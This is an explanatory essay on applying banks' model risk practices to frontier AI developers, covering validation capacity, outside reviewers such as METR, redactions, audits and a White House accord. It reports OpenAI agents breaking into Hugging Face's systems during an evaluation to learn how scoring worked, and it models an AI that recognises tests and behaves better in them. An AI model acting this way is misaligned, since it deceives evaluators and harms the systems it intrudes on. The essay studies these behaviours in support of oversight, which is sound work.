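Whether the bank has enough staff time for a combination depends mostly on how many of the new models belong in Tier 1. If only 90 of the 45,000 do, the same number as now, the bank could spend 12 weeks fully validating each of those and four weeks reviewing each of 299 models chosen at random from the rest. That would take 2,276 review-weeks, less than the 2,790 it now spends on new models. If a fifth of the 45,000 belong in Tier 1, the full validations alone would take 108,000 review-weeks.

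A bank could reasonably approve a pipeline for low-consequence models, cap their total exposure and check a sample of the results. But it would do better to build fewer models that set capital or trading limits than to review them less carefully.

### Where does the comparison with banks fail?

#### One model, many uses

Validators judge a bank model against its stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same model may write code, answer medical questions and control other agents. Federal Reserve guidance advises banks to consider further analysis when they extend a model beyond its original use, but people may find new uses for a general-purpose model every day.

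A bank can avoid much of this difficulty by approving one use at a time, but the model's developer has to decide whether to release the model before it knows what customers will do with it. The developer can forbid some uses and monitor others, but it will always have evidence for only some of the model's uses.

#### Results that nobody sees

A bank can compare a value-at-risk (VaR) model's forecasts with about 250 daily results a year. AI developers worry about systems that could cause a catastrophe, and a year without one is little help in telling whether the chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. They have to rely on tests and argument instead.

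AI developers' tests can also stop working. According to the security blog, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy for its models to be useful for measuring their progress, which made the company less sure of its "low" risk rating. Banks have a similar problem with money-laundering models, but they can at least assume that criminals will keep trying to launder money, and can look for some of the cases afterwards.

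#### Models that recognise a test

A VaR model produces the same output whether or not someone is validating it, but an AI agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. The incident shows agents going to great lengths to find out how they would be scored, though it doesn't show that a model behaved well in a test and badly afterwards.

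Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of ordinary cases, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and makes no mistakes in those. Testers will see mistakes in only 0.4 per cent of tests, and the model will have a 30 per cent chance of getting through 299 independent tests without a mistake. If it behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere, that chance would be 0.2 per cent.

More tests of the same kind would not remove this bias. Developers can make tests more like real work, but the stronger check is to monitor the model in actual use and compare its error rate there with its error rate in tests. A large gap would suggest that the tests are misleading.

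#### Reviewers who need an invitation

Bank supervisors do not need a bank's permission to examine it, and they can require managers to fix the problems they find. AI developers mostly have no such supervisor. METR reviewed Anthropic at the company's invitation, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review.

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

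METR has one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are confidential. It could tell the public that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

### Who wants to apply bank practices to AI?

Most of the proposals concern banks' own use of AI. In January 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that banks' language models had to meet the existing expectations for model risk (ABA Banking Journal, *Regulators say banks responsible for ensuring AI complies with law*, 2024). In 2026 the agencies instead left generative AI out of SR 26-2. Two weeks later Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, said that regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future" (ABA Banking Journal, *Bowman*, 2026).

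In September 2026, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued that examiners should rely on their existing tools. In its framework, published six weeks later, the OCC tells examiners to supplement their existing practices, which gives his argument some support. State bank supervisors also issued an AI examination framework in September 2026.

In *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett suggests how AI developers could adopt the division of responsibility that banks use. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), he argues for internal auditors who report directly to the board. These auditors could tell directors when risk controls do not work and give whistleblowers someone to approach. He accepts that auditors slow a company down, may come under the influence of senior managers, and are useful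 only if they can recognise bad practice.

The London Whale case supports Schuett's caution about influence, because JPMorgan had all three lines. His proposal would still give directors a source of information other than the managers who want to release the next model.

In October 2025 the American Bankers Association said that model risk guidance predated recent advances in technology and needed updating, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025). The association preferred voluntary standards and certification for companies that supply AI. A certificate could save thousands of banks from repeating the same basic tests of one model. It would be less useful for judging whether the model suits a particular bank's loans, and a mistake by the certifier would affect every bank that relied on it.

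Hsu suggested that companies that supply AI share responsibility with those that use it, as cloud computing companies do with their customers. For a pipeline, the supplier could be responsible for the language model and the bank for the credit models built with it. The contract would have to specify who pays when a fault in the language model causes a fault in a credit model.

Technology executives disagree about outside checks in general. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would safely control the pace of AI themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said AI companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers, and President Trump rejected new rules.

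### Who checks AI developers now?

In September 2026 Anthropic said it would embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk staff. They are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of work that Claude leads. Altman also supported the idea of evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI separately promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and published six cases, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*

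Embedded evaluators would have access similar to that of a bank's validators but less authority, since the duties Anthropic listed do not include refusing to approve a model. Anthropic also decides whom to invite. Even so, people who work inside a company for months are more likely to notice a missing control than people who read its reports.

AI developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. In its risk reports, Anthropic similarly argues that the risk from its models is low. A safety case resembles the documentation that a bank's model developers write, so its value depends on who challenges it.

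METR's reviews have led to some changes. METR (2026) examined an 11 February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and received a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research and again expected the company to revise the public version. These changes were to documents, so they are weak evidence of influence under the Federal Reserve and OCC's old test, which looked for changes to a model or its use. The evidence would be stronger if a developer had delayed or restricted a model because an outside reviewer objected.

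Reviews have begun to cover several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Comparing developers could show whether one has weaker controls than the rest, which is hard to judge by reviewing one company alone. But all four took part voluntarily, and a developer with poor controls has the most reason to decline.

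The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is closer, on paper, to a bank's structure. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. With such a committee, an auditor could report to directors who rank above the managers in charge of a model. But the accord is voluntary and not legally binding, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

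Audits required by statute, as in Illinois's SB 315, would depend less on the company's goodwill. Their effectiveness would depend on whether auditors could see unreleased models and the pipelines that build them, and on whether anyone could make a company stop using a model that failed.
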